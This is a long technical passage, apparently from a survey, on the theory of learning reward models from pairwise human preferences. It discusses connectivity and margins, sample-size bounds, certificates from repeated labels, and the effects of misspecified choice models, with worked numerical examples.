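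Suppose there are two features, correctness and length, and the compared responses differ a lot in correctness but little in length. If Σ has 2 on the diagonal for correctness, 0.02 for length and zeros elsewhere, the connectivity is 0.02. An error of 1 in the weight on length adds 0.02 to the mean squared gap error in the data, but it adds 2 for two independent draws from Q. So a reward model could predict the compared choices well and still strongly favour long answers.

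A linear model can also solve the problem in the example with four responses. If the reward is one unknown weight times one known feature, comparing A with B determines the weight, provided that the feature differs between them, and the weight then determines the gap between A and C. This depends on the model being right. Expanding the class of reward functions cannot raise the connectivity, because the smallest ratio is then taken over more pairs of functions. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating connectivity for a linear model first. If it is low there, it is also low for any class that contains the linear one.

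The choice of pairs then becomes a problem of experimental design. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) propose ODPO, which selects pairs from a large pool before anyone labels them. It uses only the differences between the responses' features and aims to cover every direction in which candidate responses differ. They point out that comparing two excellent responses teaches little if their features are nearly the same.

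This is compatible with the earlier result that an online learner does best by comparing responses of nearly equal reward. The information a comparison gives about the weights depends on the product of the curvature and zzᵀ, so the most informative pairs have similar rewards and very different features. Scheid and colleagues assume that features and weights each have length at most 1. Reward gaps are then at most 2, the curvature is never below 0.105, and the feature differences matter much more than the flatness of the sigmoid. With a wider range of rewards, a design that ignores the curvature could select many pairs with large reward gaps.

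Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose a different theory, based on similarity between responses, in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*. They draw a graph with one kind of edge for comparisons and another for responses that a pretrained model already treats as related. They measure the uncertainty about a reward gap along paths that combine both kinds of edge, so a comparison between two responses also gives information about related responses. The theory assumes that a trained reward model uses the information along these paths about as well as an ideal statistician would.

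The paper proposes generating responses as a tree, in which many responses share their opening text. According to its analysis, the tree is better than independent responses only when the possible responses are very diverse and the data are limited, and independent responses are better under another set of conditions.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 comparisons for each of three tasks. Language models trained with the tree-based reward model beat those trained with the ordinary one in 74% of comparisons on dialogue, 63% on mathematics problems and 58% on dialogue summaries. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. For tree-structured pairs, it also saw the shared opening, which may have made labelling easier. The experiment supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better-connected comparisons rather than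 easier labelling, and it doesn't measure reward error.

### From excess loss to correct rankings

Pukdee and colleagues' main theorem on estimation error combines connectivity with the curvature bound. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is in the model class and that all rewards are bounded. For two independent draws from Q,

mean squared gap error ≤ (2/connectivity) · (mean squared gap error on the compared pairs) ≤ 4κε/connectivity.

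The factor of 2 in the first step comes from the variance identity, and the second step is the bound from excess cross-entropy. The theorem then replaces ε with a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant, the result is

(κ/connectivity) · [complexity + ln(1 + exp(R)) · √(ln(2/δ)/n)],

where n is the number of comparisons and the complexity term measures how well the model class can fit random labels on the same pairs. How quickly the bracket shrinks with more data is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.

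For ten responses with gaps of at most 2 and an excess of 0.01 nats, the first formula limits the root-mean-square gap error to 0.41 if people compared all pairs, and to 1.9 if they compared only neighbours in a chain. An error of 1.9 would be nearly as large as the largest true gap.

A second theorem concerns ranking accuracy, the probability that the reward model puts two independent draws from Q in the right order. If the true gap is at least k and the gap error is smaller than k, the learned gap has the right sign. The probability of a gap error of k or more is at most the mean squared gap error divided by k², by Markov's inequality. Hence, for every k > 0,

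accuracy ≥ P(true gap at least k) − (mean squared gap error)/k².

Pukdee and colleagues substitute their bound on the mean squared gap error into the last term and choose the k that gives the tightest bound. Suppose 80% of pairs have a true gap of at least 1. With k = 1, the root-mean-square error of 0.41 guarantees an accuracy of at least 63%. With the error of 1.9, the guaranteed accuracy is below 13% for any k up to 2, while random guessing would achieve 50%.

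Large true reward gaps, which the paper calls margins, leave more room for error. Doubling every true reward doubles the gap error that a ranking can tolerate, but it also moves pairs to flatter parts of the sigmoid, where the preference probability changes less with the gap. For a pair that people compare directly, the standard error of the estimated gap is smallest relative to the gap when the gap is about 2.4, where people prefer the higher-reward response 92% of the time. At larger gaps, the relative error grows, although the sign of the gap keeps getting easier to learn.

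But the order of two responses that people never compare directly depends on the sizes of other gaps, as it did earlier for A and B when people compared each only with C. The theorem treats every pair this way because its proof relies on the size of the gap error. Its guarantee therefore gets worse once κ, which increases exponentially with the gaps, grows faster than k².

### Synthetic tests of margin and connectivity

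Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on 16 random vectors that served as both prompts and responses. They defined the true reward of a response as the cosine similarity between two small neural-network representations, and trained a network of the same form on simulated choices.

The first experiment changed the margins by replacing the true rewards for each prompt with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that the rewards of any two responses differed by at least 0.125. Accuracy rose substantially when there were few comparisons, and less when there were more. It improved most on the pairs whose rewards had been closest. Since rewards stayed between −1 and 1, this experiment tests the benefit of separating near-ties but not the drawback of a flatter sigmoid.

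The second experiment kept the same true reward r but changed which responses appeared in the data. The rejected response was drawn with probability proportional to exp(αr), for α between −16 and 16. In this design, the preferred response has probability proportional to exp((α + 1)r), so both responses are nearly always among the best at α = 16 and among the worst at α = −16. Values of α near the middle of the range give a mix of good and bad responses.

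Estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 for α = −0.5, where the two distributions mirror each other, and fell to 0.033 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. Data sets with low connectivity generally had low accuracy, but so did some with high connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the definition of connectivity, which describes the worst possible error rather than the error that training produces. The estimates at the extremes also varied widely across repeated runs, with a relative standard deviation of 96% at α = −16 and 44% at α = 16. Gradient descent searched for the smallest ratio, and an incomplete search can only overestimate it.

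In a third experiment, the researchers multiplied the true rewards by different factors and chose the rejected responses to make connectivity as high as possible. This raised connectivity at every scale, but it improved accuracy only when the rewards were large, because near-ties limited accuracy when they were small. The method needs the true reward to choose the responses, so developers can't use it directly to collect data.

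### Four preference data sets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. Each model was a linear function of fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They tested all four models on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four data sets, after relabelling them with an existing Skywork reward model. They measured connectivity between the training pairs and the test pairs. The figures are averages over five runs.

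| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both margin and connectivity. SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have much lower connectivity. UltraFeedback gives higher accuracy than SHP, with lower connectivity but a larger margin. They describe HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as focused on safety and UltraFeedback as general instruction-following, which would explain why HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF connect poorly to the test pairs.

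The results show that connectivity can be computed for a real data set and that margin alone doesn't predict accuracy. They can't show that connectivity caused the differences in accuracy, because the data sets also differ in topics, responses and labelling method, and only one matches the test data. A linear fit of accuracy on margin and connectivity would have three coefficients for four points, so almost any four results would look consistent with it. Connectivity also doesn't order the two weakest data sets correctly. It is about four times higher for HH-RLHF than for PKU-SafeRLHF, but their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, which is within the noise.

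Both measured quantities are also hard to interpret because the table reports learned margins rather than the true margins in the theorem. A margin near 10 implies that annotators would almost always choose the same response, so margins this large probably reflect overconfident models more than consistent annotators.

Connectivity would be 1 if the training and test pairs had the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity on its own test set is only 0.0009. The paper does not explain this. One plausible reason is that the embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the smallest eigenvalue of such a large matrix is hard to estimate from 10,000 comparisons. If 0.0009 is accurate, the mean squared gap error could be about 1,100 times larger on the test pairs than on the training pairs, and the bound would guarantee nothing about a reward model that ranks 82% of the test pairs correctly.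 A more convincing test would draw many training sets from a single source, with the same labels and similar margins, and vary only which pairs they contain.

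## How many comparisons does a guarantee take, and can it be computed for a real reward model?

Every bound on reward error so far assumes that the average divergence between the true and predicted choices is small. A developer can prove before training that n comparisons will make it small, or measure it after training on fresh labels. The proofs require far more comparisons than developers have, or contain constants that nobody can compute. The measurement requires a second label on a sample of the pairs, and it is useful only if people are rarely close to unanimous.

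### The basic maximum-likelihood bound

Suppose the developer has a finite list F of candidate reward functions, and one of them reproduces the true choice probabilities (realisability). The data are n independent draws from the comparison distribution, with one label each. Minimising cross-entropy then picks the candidate that gives the observed labels the highest probability, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared Hellinger distance from the truth satisfies

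average H² ≤ ln(|F|/δ)/n.

The proof is short. Fix a candidate f. For each comparison, divide the probability that f gives to the observed label by its true probability, and take the square root. On a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, the expected value of this root is

p√(q/p) + (1 − p)√((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − H².

Because the comparisons are independent, the product of all n roots has expected value (1 − average H²)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−n · average H²). By Markov's inequality, the product for a given candidate exceeds (|F|/δ) · exp(−n · average H²) with probability at most δ/|F|. The probability that this happens for at least one candidate on the list is at most δ. For the maximum-likelihood estimate, the product is at least 1, because the true function is on the list and the estimate fits the labels at least as well. So, with probability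 at least 1 − δ, 1 ≤ (|F|/δ) · exp(−n · average H²), and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The square root does the work here. Without it, the ratio has expected value 1 for every candidate, good or bad.

The Hellinger bound on the gap error, e² ≤ π²κH², now gives

mean of e² ≤ π²κ · ln(|F|/δ)/n.

Take ln(|F|/δ) = 100.

| Gap bound R | Root-mean-square gap error guaranteed by 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed to guarantee an error of 1 |
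|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 9,400 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 148,000 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 14.7 | 21.7 million |

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training pairs, which would be just enough for R = 5. But with δ = 0.05, a value of 100 corresponds to about 10⁴² candidates, and five 32-bit parameters have more possible settings than that.

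The count n also has to be a count of independent labels, so pairs extracted from a single ranking don't count separately.

### Infinite lists

A reward model with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so |F| must be replaced with a count of settings that differ noticeably. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the bracketing number. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function on the choice probabilities, and it contains every reward model whose predictions lie between them on every pair. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of width ε that together contain the whole class. The paper notes that this number has the same order as the more familiar covering number, which counts the balls of radius ε needed to cover the class, because each choice has only two outcomes.

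The proof barely changes. In place of each candidate, use the upper function of its bracket. That function gives the labels at least as high a probability as any reward model inside the bracket, so the product of roots is still at least 1 for the bracket that contains the estimate. If the upper and lower functions differ by at most ε in total over the two labels, the expected root rises by at most √ε, and

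average H² ≤ ln(N(ε)/δ)/n + √ε.

With ε = 1/n², the extra term is only 1/n. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) calls such results standard and cites Sara van de Geer's work from 2000. *LEASE* (2024) has a version for squared errors in probability with brackets of width 1/n, but it multiplies the bound by an unspecified absolute constant.

For a linear reward with d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number is at most of order d · ln(LB/ε), where L and B again limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. A grid over the weights gives the explicit bound N(ε) ≤ (1 + 4LB/ε)ᵈ. If d = 10, n = 100,000 and gaps are at most 5, the guaranteed root-mean-square gap error is 1.9. With the same n but d = 4,096, a common size for a language model's embeddings, the bound on H² exceeds 1, the largest value H² can take, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error of 1 at this d would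 take about 250 million comparisons.

### Linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues treat the linear case without counting candidates. Δw, z and Σ are again the weight error, the feature difference of a pair and the average of zzᵀ, this time over the n training comparisons. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(Δwᵀ(Σ + λI)Δw) ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here γ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, so 1/γ is κ evaluated at the largest possible gap, 2LB. C is a universal constant that the paper does not specify.

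When Σ is invertible, λ can be zero, and we can work out a value for C. Let g be the gradient of the training loss at the true weights. The fitted weights have a training loss no higher than the true weights, so Taylor's theorem gives

(1/(2κ)) · ΔwᵀΣΔw ≤ −g · Δw ≤ √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) · √(ΔwᵀΣΔw),

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by the last factor leaves √(ΔwᵀΣΔw) ≤ 2κ√(gᵀΣ⁻¹g). The gradient g is an average of label noise times z, and the label noise on each comparison has variance at most 1/4. A standard tail inequality for quadratic forms then limits gᵀΣ⁻¹g, and the result is

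ΔwᵀΣΔw ≤ κ² · [d + 2√(d · ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)]/n.

The bracketed term is at most 3(d + ln(1/δ)), so C = √3 is large enough. The left side is the mean squared gap error on the training pairs.

With 4,096 features, R = 5 and δ = 0.05, this bound needs 98 million comparisons to guarantee a root-mean-square gap error of 1, which is fewer than 250 million but still impractical. The factor κ² is largely an artefact of the proof, which assumes that every label is as noisy as a coin flip and every pair has the smallest curvature, although no pair can have both when R is large. Label noise has variance p(1 − p), which equals the curvature at the true gap, so labels are nearly noiseless on pairs where the sigmoid is flat. In large samples the expected squared gap error is therefore at most about κd/n, and 616,000 comparisons would be enough to bring that down to 1. But this is an approximation for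 large n, with no bound on how large n must be.

As in the earlier example of correctness and length, the bound measures error only in directions along which the compared responses differ. This can be harmless, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the first weight, but that weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so an error in it doesn't change which response ranks higher.

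*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the comparisons don't determine the reward of the best response. Four responses have features (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the true weights are 0.1, −0.1 and 1, so the fourth response is the best by a wide margin. People compare the first response with the second and the second with the third. Those comparisons determine the first two weights, but the third weight, which equals the fourth response's reward, can take any value without changing the choices the model predicts for them.

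Adding λI makes the left side of the bound sensitive to every direction, but it adds no information. In a direction that the data miss, the left side is √λ times the weight error, and the right side is at least C√λ · B. Dividing both by √λ shows that the bound can't limit the weight error to less than CB, which is roughly the limit already implied by the assumption on the length of the weights. Connectivity measures this same difficulty.

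More labels also don't reduce errors in the features themselves. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study interactions in which part of the state, such as a user's goals, is hidden and a learned model has to infer it. Their bound on the error in the reward weights has a statistical term that vanishes as people make more comparisons, and two terms that don't depend on the number of comparisons, one for the inference model's errors and one for the bias from regularisation.

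### One over n, or one over its square root

In both the maximum-likelihood and linear bounds, the squared gap error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the root-mean-square error takes four times as many comparisons. In other guarantees, the squared error falls only as 1/√n, so halving the root-mean-square error takes sixteen times as many.

The slower rate comes from a cruder proof, which bounds how far the training loss of any reward model in the class can be from its expected loss. That distance is typically of order 1/√n because the training loss is an average of n noisy terms. The estimate's excess cross-entropy is at most twice the largest such distance, so it also falls as 1/√n, and so does the squared gap error.

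The rate, however, depends on the difference between the estimate's loss and the true function's loss on the same labels. On any one comparison, these losses differ by at most the gap error, so the variance of the difference is at most the mean squared gap error, which is at most 2κε, where ε is the excess cross-entropy. A candidate with excess ε can look as good as the true function only if chance produces a deviation of about ε, and the typical deviation is √(2κε/n). Setting the two equal gives ε of about 2κ/n. The rate is faster because the noise shrinks as the candidate gets closer to the true function. The square-root argument in the first proof reaches the same rate without the factor of κ.

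The sampling term in the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues, ln(1 + exp(R)) · √(ln(2/δ)/n), shrinks at the slow rate of 1/√n. With R = 5, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.030 nats. If we ignore the theorem's constant and complexity term, this sampling error alone allows a root-mean-square gap error of 3.0, compared with 1.2 from the maximum-likelihood bound with 10⁴² candidates.

The slow argument has the advantage of not needing the true function to be in the class. Drago and colleagues prove a 1/√n bound on the KL divergence for their model with several objectives and four possible answers. If people's choices fall outside the model, the same proof bounds the divergence by the smallest divergence that any model in the class can achieve plus the same sampling term. The fast proof for a finite list fails at its last step when the true function isn't on the list, because the product may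 then be less than 1.

### Deep networks

With 16 bits per parameter, a computer can store only finitely many different networks, so ln|F| is at most about 11 times the number of parameters. For a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the size of InstructGPT's, the basic bound guarantees a gap error of at most 1 only with about 6 trillion comparisons, even at R = 2.

A theory for deep networks does not change the conclusions much. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They split the excess loss into a sampling error and an approximation error, which arises when the network cannot represent the true reward exactly. A bigger network lowers the approximation error but raises the sampling error.

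The bound on the sampling error grows as √(depth × parameters / comparisons). With 6 billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 245 before counting the depth or the other factors. By comparison, predicting a probability of one half everywhere gives a loss of 0.69.

If developers choose the network's size to suit the data, and the true reward is a smooth function of its inputs, the part of the bound that reflects squared reward error falls as

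n^(−β/(d + 2β)),

where d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives the reward has). For d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 inputs the exponent is −1/2050, and no amount of data would make a visible difference.

Reward models trained on 100,000 comparisons predict fresh choices well above chance, so these guarantees clearly leave out something relevant. They cover the worst function that fits the labels, but a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and training probably changes it only a little. A bound that accounted for this would need a measure of how far training can move the predictions, and the number of parameters is a very poor measure of that.

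### A bound without a complexity term

Chen and colleagues begin from a complaint that earlier bounds cannot be computed. Those bounds depend on the complexity of the reward class, on the unknown true parameters, or on constants that do not vanish as the data grow. Their own bound has no complexity term, and a second version uses the learned parameters in place of the true ones. (The journal dates the paper March 2025, though the ML Anthology catalogue lists it under 2026.)

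For linear rewards, the improvement is smaller than the title suggests. Chen and colleagues compare their bound with that of Zhu and colleagues at a fixed positive λ, where the term λB² never goes away. But Zhu and colleagues allow λ to be zero when Σ is invertible, and recommend letting it shrink as 1/n otherwise. Chen and colleagues require Σ to be invertible in any case. At λ = 0, their bound is

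√(ΔwᵀΣΔw) ≤ κ · √([d + 2√(d · ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)]/n),

which has the same rate and the same κ, and differs in giving the constants. It also agrees with the explicit bound above, apart from having 2/δ in place of 1/δ. Their proof drops the factor of one half in Taylor's theorem, but it also allows for label noise spread over an interval twice as wide as necessary, and in this case the two cancel.

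The nonlinear case is where they add something. The extension by Zhu and colleagues leaves an error that remains even with infinite data. Chen and colleagues replace the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, and let α be the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting Σ. If x is the size of the parameter error, measured through Σ as before, they show that

a₁x − a₂x² ≤ a₀,

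where a₀ shrinks as 1/√n, a₁ tends to 1/κ when λ = 0, and a₂ grows with the curvature of the reward in its parameters. This inequality holds if x is small, roughly κa₀ or less, but also if x is very large. To rule out the large values, the theorem assumes that the parameter space is small enough not to contain them.

That assumption restricts the theorem to reward models that are almost linear in their parameters. Together, the constants imply that the reward's gradient changes by less than 1/(4d) of its maximum length between the centre of the parameter space and the edge, where d is now the number of parameters. For 84 parameters, that is 0.3%.

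The bound also requires α > 0. Σ is an average of n rank-one matrices, so α is zero whenever there are more parameters than comparisons, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is then vacuous. More data would not help for a ReLU network, because doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every reward unchanged. There is therefore always a direction in parameter space along which every comparison has zero gradient. The second version of the bound uses the learned parameters, but it still contains limits on the first three derivatives over the whole parameter space and still assumes realisability.

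Their experiments test the data collection method that the bound suggests, choosing new pairs that raise α. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the reward model had the 84 parameters mentioned above. They trained it on 100 comparisons labelled with the simulator's own reward, then added 50 more and tested it on the full set of 10,000.

| Training data | Accuracy | Correlation with the true reward |
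|---|---|---|
| First 100 comparisons | 73.4% | 0.57 |
| Plus 50 random ones | 77.4% | 0.68 |
| Plus 50 chosen to raise α | 96.4% | 0.99 |

A robot trained on the third reward model also came closer to one trained on the true reward. This striking gain supports the idea that the weakest direction in the data limits the reward model, but it does not show that the bound is tight, or even that its value was below the trivial limit. A small network with simulated labels is also the easiest setting for the method. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the smallest eigenvalue is difficult for a large network.

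### A certificate from repeated labels

A developer can bound a trained reward model's divergence without this theory. The expected loss on fresh comparisons equals entropy plus divergence, so subtracting a lower bound on the entropy from that loss gives an upper bound on the divergence. Collecting two labels per pair is enough to find a lower bound on the entropy.

Suppose two people, chosen independently, label the same pair. They disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Let d now stand for the average of this over the comparison distribution. The entropy of a label satisfies

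h(p) ≥ 4 ln 2 · p(1 − p).

Both sides agree at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. Their difference is convex near p = 1/2, where it has a minimum of zero, and concave towards the two ends, where it cannot dip below zero without breaking concavity. The right side is 2 ln 2 times the probability of disagreement, so averaging over pairs gives

average entropy ≥ 2d · ln 2, and therefore average KL ≤ held-out loss − 2d · ln 2.

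If d = 0.3 and the held-out loss is 0.50 nats, the entropy is at least 0.416 nats, so the average KL divergence is at most 0.50 − 0.416 = 0.084 nats. The direct bound limits the root-mean-square gap error to 1.3 for R = 2 and to 5.0 for R = 5.

The same two numbers also give a lower bound on the reward model's error. For a given rate of disagreement, entropy is highest when people disagree equally often on every pair. For d = 0.3, this means that 82% of people prefer the same response in each pair, so the entropy is at most 0.477 nats. The divergence is therefore at least 0.023 nats and, since KL ≤ e²/8, the root-mean-square gap error is at least 0.43.

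We can tighten the upper bound by using the limit already placed on the true gaps. The entropy reaches its minimum of 2d · ln 2 only if 60% of the pairs are coin flips and people are unanimous on the other 40%, but the limit rules out unanimity. With R = 2, no preference is stronger than 88%, so the lowest possible entropy is that of a mixture of coin flips and 88% preferences. This raises the minimum entropy from 0.416 to 0.467 nats and lowers the bound on the gap error from 1.3 to 0.79. The table shows this for several ranges, and its last column gives the best certificate that a perfect reward model could obtain if all pairs were equally contentious.

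| Gap bound R | Loss 0.50, simple entropy bound | Loss 0.50, entropy bound that uses R | Perfect reward model, loss 0.477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 11.4 |

The certificate makes no assumption about the reward class, the training method or the number of training comparisons, but it does need a reliable estimate of d. With 2,000 pairs labelled twice, the standard error of d is about 0.010, which adds about 0.014 nats of uncertainty to the entropy. The pairs must also be a random sample of the held-out comparisons. If developers relabel only the difficult ones, the estimate of d is too high and the certificate is invalid. If the two labels are not fully independent, perhaps because one annotator gave both, the estimate tends to be too low, which makes the certificate weaker but still valid.

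### What real labels allow

Most public preference data are not enough to compute a certificate. Lin and colleagues observe that each pair in current open data sets usually appears once, with one label. Such data are always consistent with zero entropy, because each pair's label might have been the only one possible. The only bound left is the weak one from the held-out loss.

A few thousand second labels are enough for a data set of any size, because the certificate requires only an average over pairs. Lin and colleagues reject repeated labels as too expensive, but their calculation is for estimating each pair's choice probability separately. They find that estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels per pair when the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required.

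A language model can provide second labels cheaply. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each, and sorted the pairs by the gap between a trained reward model's scores for the two responses. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half, and it matched the original human label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer all twelve times on fewer than 40%, and it matched the human label less than half the time.

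These labels can't replace human ones in the certificate. GPT-4's disagreement with itself measures its own randomness, and its disagreement with people can be higher than people's disagreement with one another. If 80% of people prefer a response and GPT-4 picks it half the time, a human and GPT-4 disagree with probability 0.50, but two humans disagree with probability 0.32. Using 0.50 would overstate the entropy and certify a reward model that may be badly wrong.

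InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so d is about 0.27. If that agreement is typical of the data, the entropy of their labels was between 0.38 and 0.45 nats. A certificate would also need the reward model's loss on labels from the same people, but we can calculate the bound for a perfect reward model. If all pairs were equally contentious, that model's loss would be 0.446, and the certificate would limit its root-mean-square gap error to 0.40 for R = 2, 1.2 for R = 3 and 4.1 for R = 5. At this level of agreement, the bound can be informative if nearly everyone's preferences are weaker than about 95 to 5. If some preferences are as strong as 99 to 1, it may fail to certify even a perfect reward model.

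Learned gaps are often much larger than that. In the experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, they averaged about 9 to 11, and with R = 10, a divergence of 0.084 nats allows any error up to the maximum of 20. A developer can clip the gaps, recompute the held-out loss and certify the clipped model instead. Using separate limits for the true and learned gaps also helps. If true gaps are at most 2 and learned gaps at most 10, a loss of 0.50 with d = 0.3 certifies a gap error of at most 2.1. The limit for the true gaps would have to come from pairs labelled by many annotators, because with only two labels per pair, it takes a great many pairs to distinguish a preference of 95% from one of 99.99%.

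## What happens when people do not choose as the model assumes?

Repeated labels can show that a reward model's predicted probabilities are close to people's real ones. To conclude that its reward gaps are also accurate, we have to assume that people prefer the first response with probability σ(u), where u is the true gap. This assumption fails when annotators sometimes click at random, or when different annotators want different things. Training still produces a reward in these cases, but it may not be the one the developer wanted.

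### The closest Bradley–Terry distribution

The excess cross-entropy is an average KL divergence however people choose, so minimising the expected loss finds the reward function whose predictions diverge least, on average, from people's real choices. Pukdee and colleagues describe this as a KL projection of people's preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family. When no reward function fits every pair exactly, the projection balances the errors across pairs, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often.

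We can say what kind of compromise it is when the reward of each response can vary freely. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to one response's reward to zero gives

sum over opponents of (weight of the pair) · (predicted win probability − real win probability) = 0.

The projection thus gets each response's overall win rate right, even if it gets every single pair wrong.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If the three pairs are equally common, every response wins half of its comparisons, so the projection gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The average KL divergence is 0.19 nats, and more data cannot reduce it.

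Now suppose people's preferences stay the same, but only one comparison in ten is between A and C, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. The projection then gives A, B and C rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. It predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, but they actually do so only 20% of the time.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection on synthetic data. They started with choice probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model, then perturbed them so that no reward function fits them but the projection stays the same. The reward error in the table is the root-mean-square distance from the projection, and the probability error is the mean absolute error of the predicted choice probabilities.

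| Comparisons | Reward error, a reward fits | Reward error, no reward fits | Probability error, a reward fits | Probability error, no reward fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The learned reward approaches the projection in both settings, but the probability error levels off near 0.066 when no reward fits the preferences exactly, compared with 0.028 when one does. When a reward does fit, a reward error of about 0.1 corresponds to a probability error of about 0.03, so most of the 0.066 must come from the perturbation, not from a shortage of data.

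This confirms the theory under favourable conditions. The perturbation keeps the projection at the original reward by design, but real departures from the model can also move the projection.

### A bound with two sources of error

Suppose each pair has a true gap u, but people prefer the first response with some probability p that differs from σ(u). Define the model error as the root-mean-square of p − σ(u) over the compared pairs, and the fitting error as the root-mean-square of p − σ(v), where v is the learned gap. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square of σ(v) − σ(u) is at most the sum of the two. If all gaps are within R, the earlier bound for total variation turns this into

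root-mean-square gap error ≤ (model error + fitting error)/σ'(R).

For R = 5, the bound permits a gap error of 3.0 when the total error in probability is 0.02. The largest error actually possible on one pair is 1.4, because lowering the probability by 0.02 from a true gap of 5 gives a gap of 3.6.

A model error of this size can easily arise. If annotators answer at random in 4% of comparisons, then p = 0.96σ(u) + 0.02, which is always within 0.02 of σ(u). With unlimited labels for a single pair, a reward model would learn a true gap of 1 as 0.95, a gap of 5 as 3.6 and a gap of 10 as 3.9. Random answers shrink the gaps just as label smoothing does, but here the developer doesn't know the rate, so can't undo the shrinkage.

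The fitting error need not vanish with more data, because there may be no reward function that reproduces p. If the class of reward functions is convex and contains the true reward, however, the model error alone limits the gap error once data are unlimited. By the convexity argument that Agarwal and colleagues use, with 1/κ as the lower limit on the second derivative, the expected loss at the true reward exceeds the minimum by at least (mean of e²)/(2κ). That excess is also at most the average KL divergence from p to σ(u). Therefore

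mean of e² ≤ 2κ · average KL(p ‖ σ(u)).

For the careless annotators and a true gap of 5, this limits the gap error to 2.2, while the actual error is 1.4.

### Small errors in a model of human behaviour

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked the same question about demonstrations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, a person performs a task, such as steering a vehicle, and a learner infers the reward from the person's actions. The learner assumes a model of how people act for any given reward, but the person's behaviour differs from the model. Hong and colleagues measure this difference with KL divergence and ask how far the inferred reward parameters can be from the true ones.

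Their first result is that a small error in the assumed model of human choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any data set, any assumed model and every ε > 0, there is a human policy whose KL divergence from the assumed model is below ε in every state and for every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter settings. This does not require the person to act in unlikely ways, since every action in the data is their most likely action under the true reward.

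The construction changes the human policy only at the actions in the data set. With continuous actions, a very narrow spike in the probability density can contain almost no probability, so it barely affects the KL divergence. But maximum likelihood depends on the density at exactly the observed actions. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to occur in practice, because a person whose policy had such a spike would almost never take a slightly different action instead.

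This construction does not work for comparisons between two responses, because each comparison has only two outcomes and neither can have a density that rises without limit. A small model error can still allow a very wrong reward if the reward gaps are unbounded or the compared pairs do not cover every direction in which rewards can vary.

The second result gives an upper bound under an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the negative log-probability of the action must curve upwards by at least a constant c > 0 in every direction of the reward parameters. The expected squared parameter error is then at most

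(2/c) · average KL divergence from the person's policy to the assumed model.

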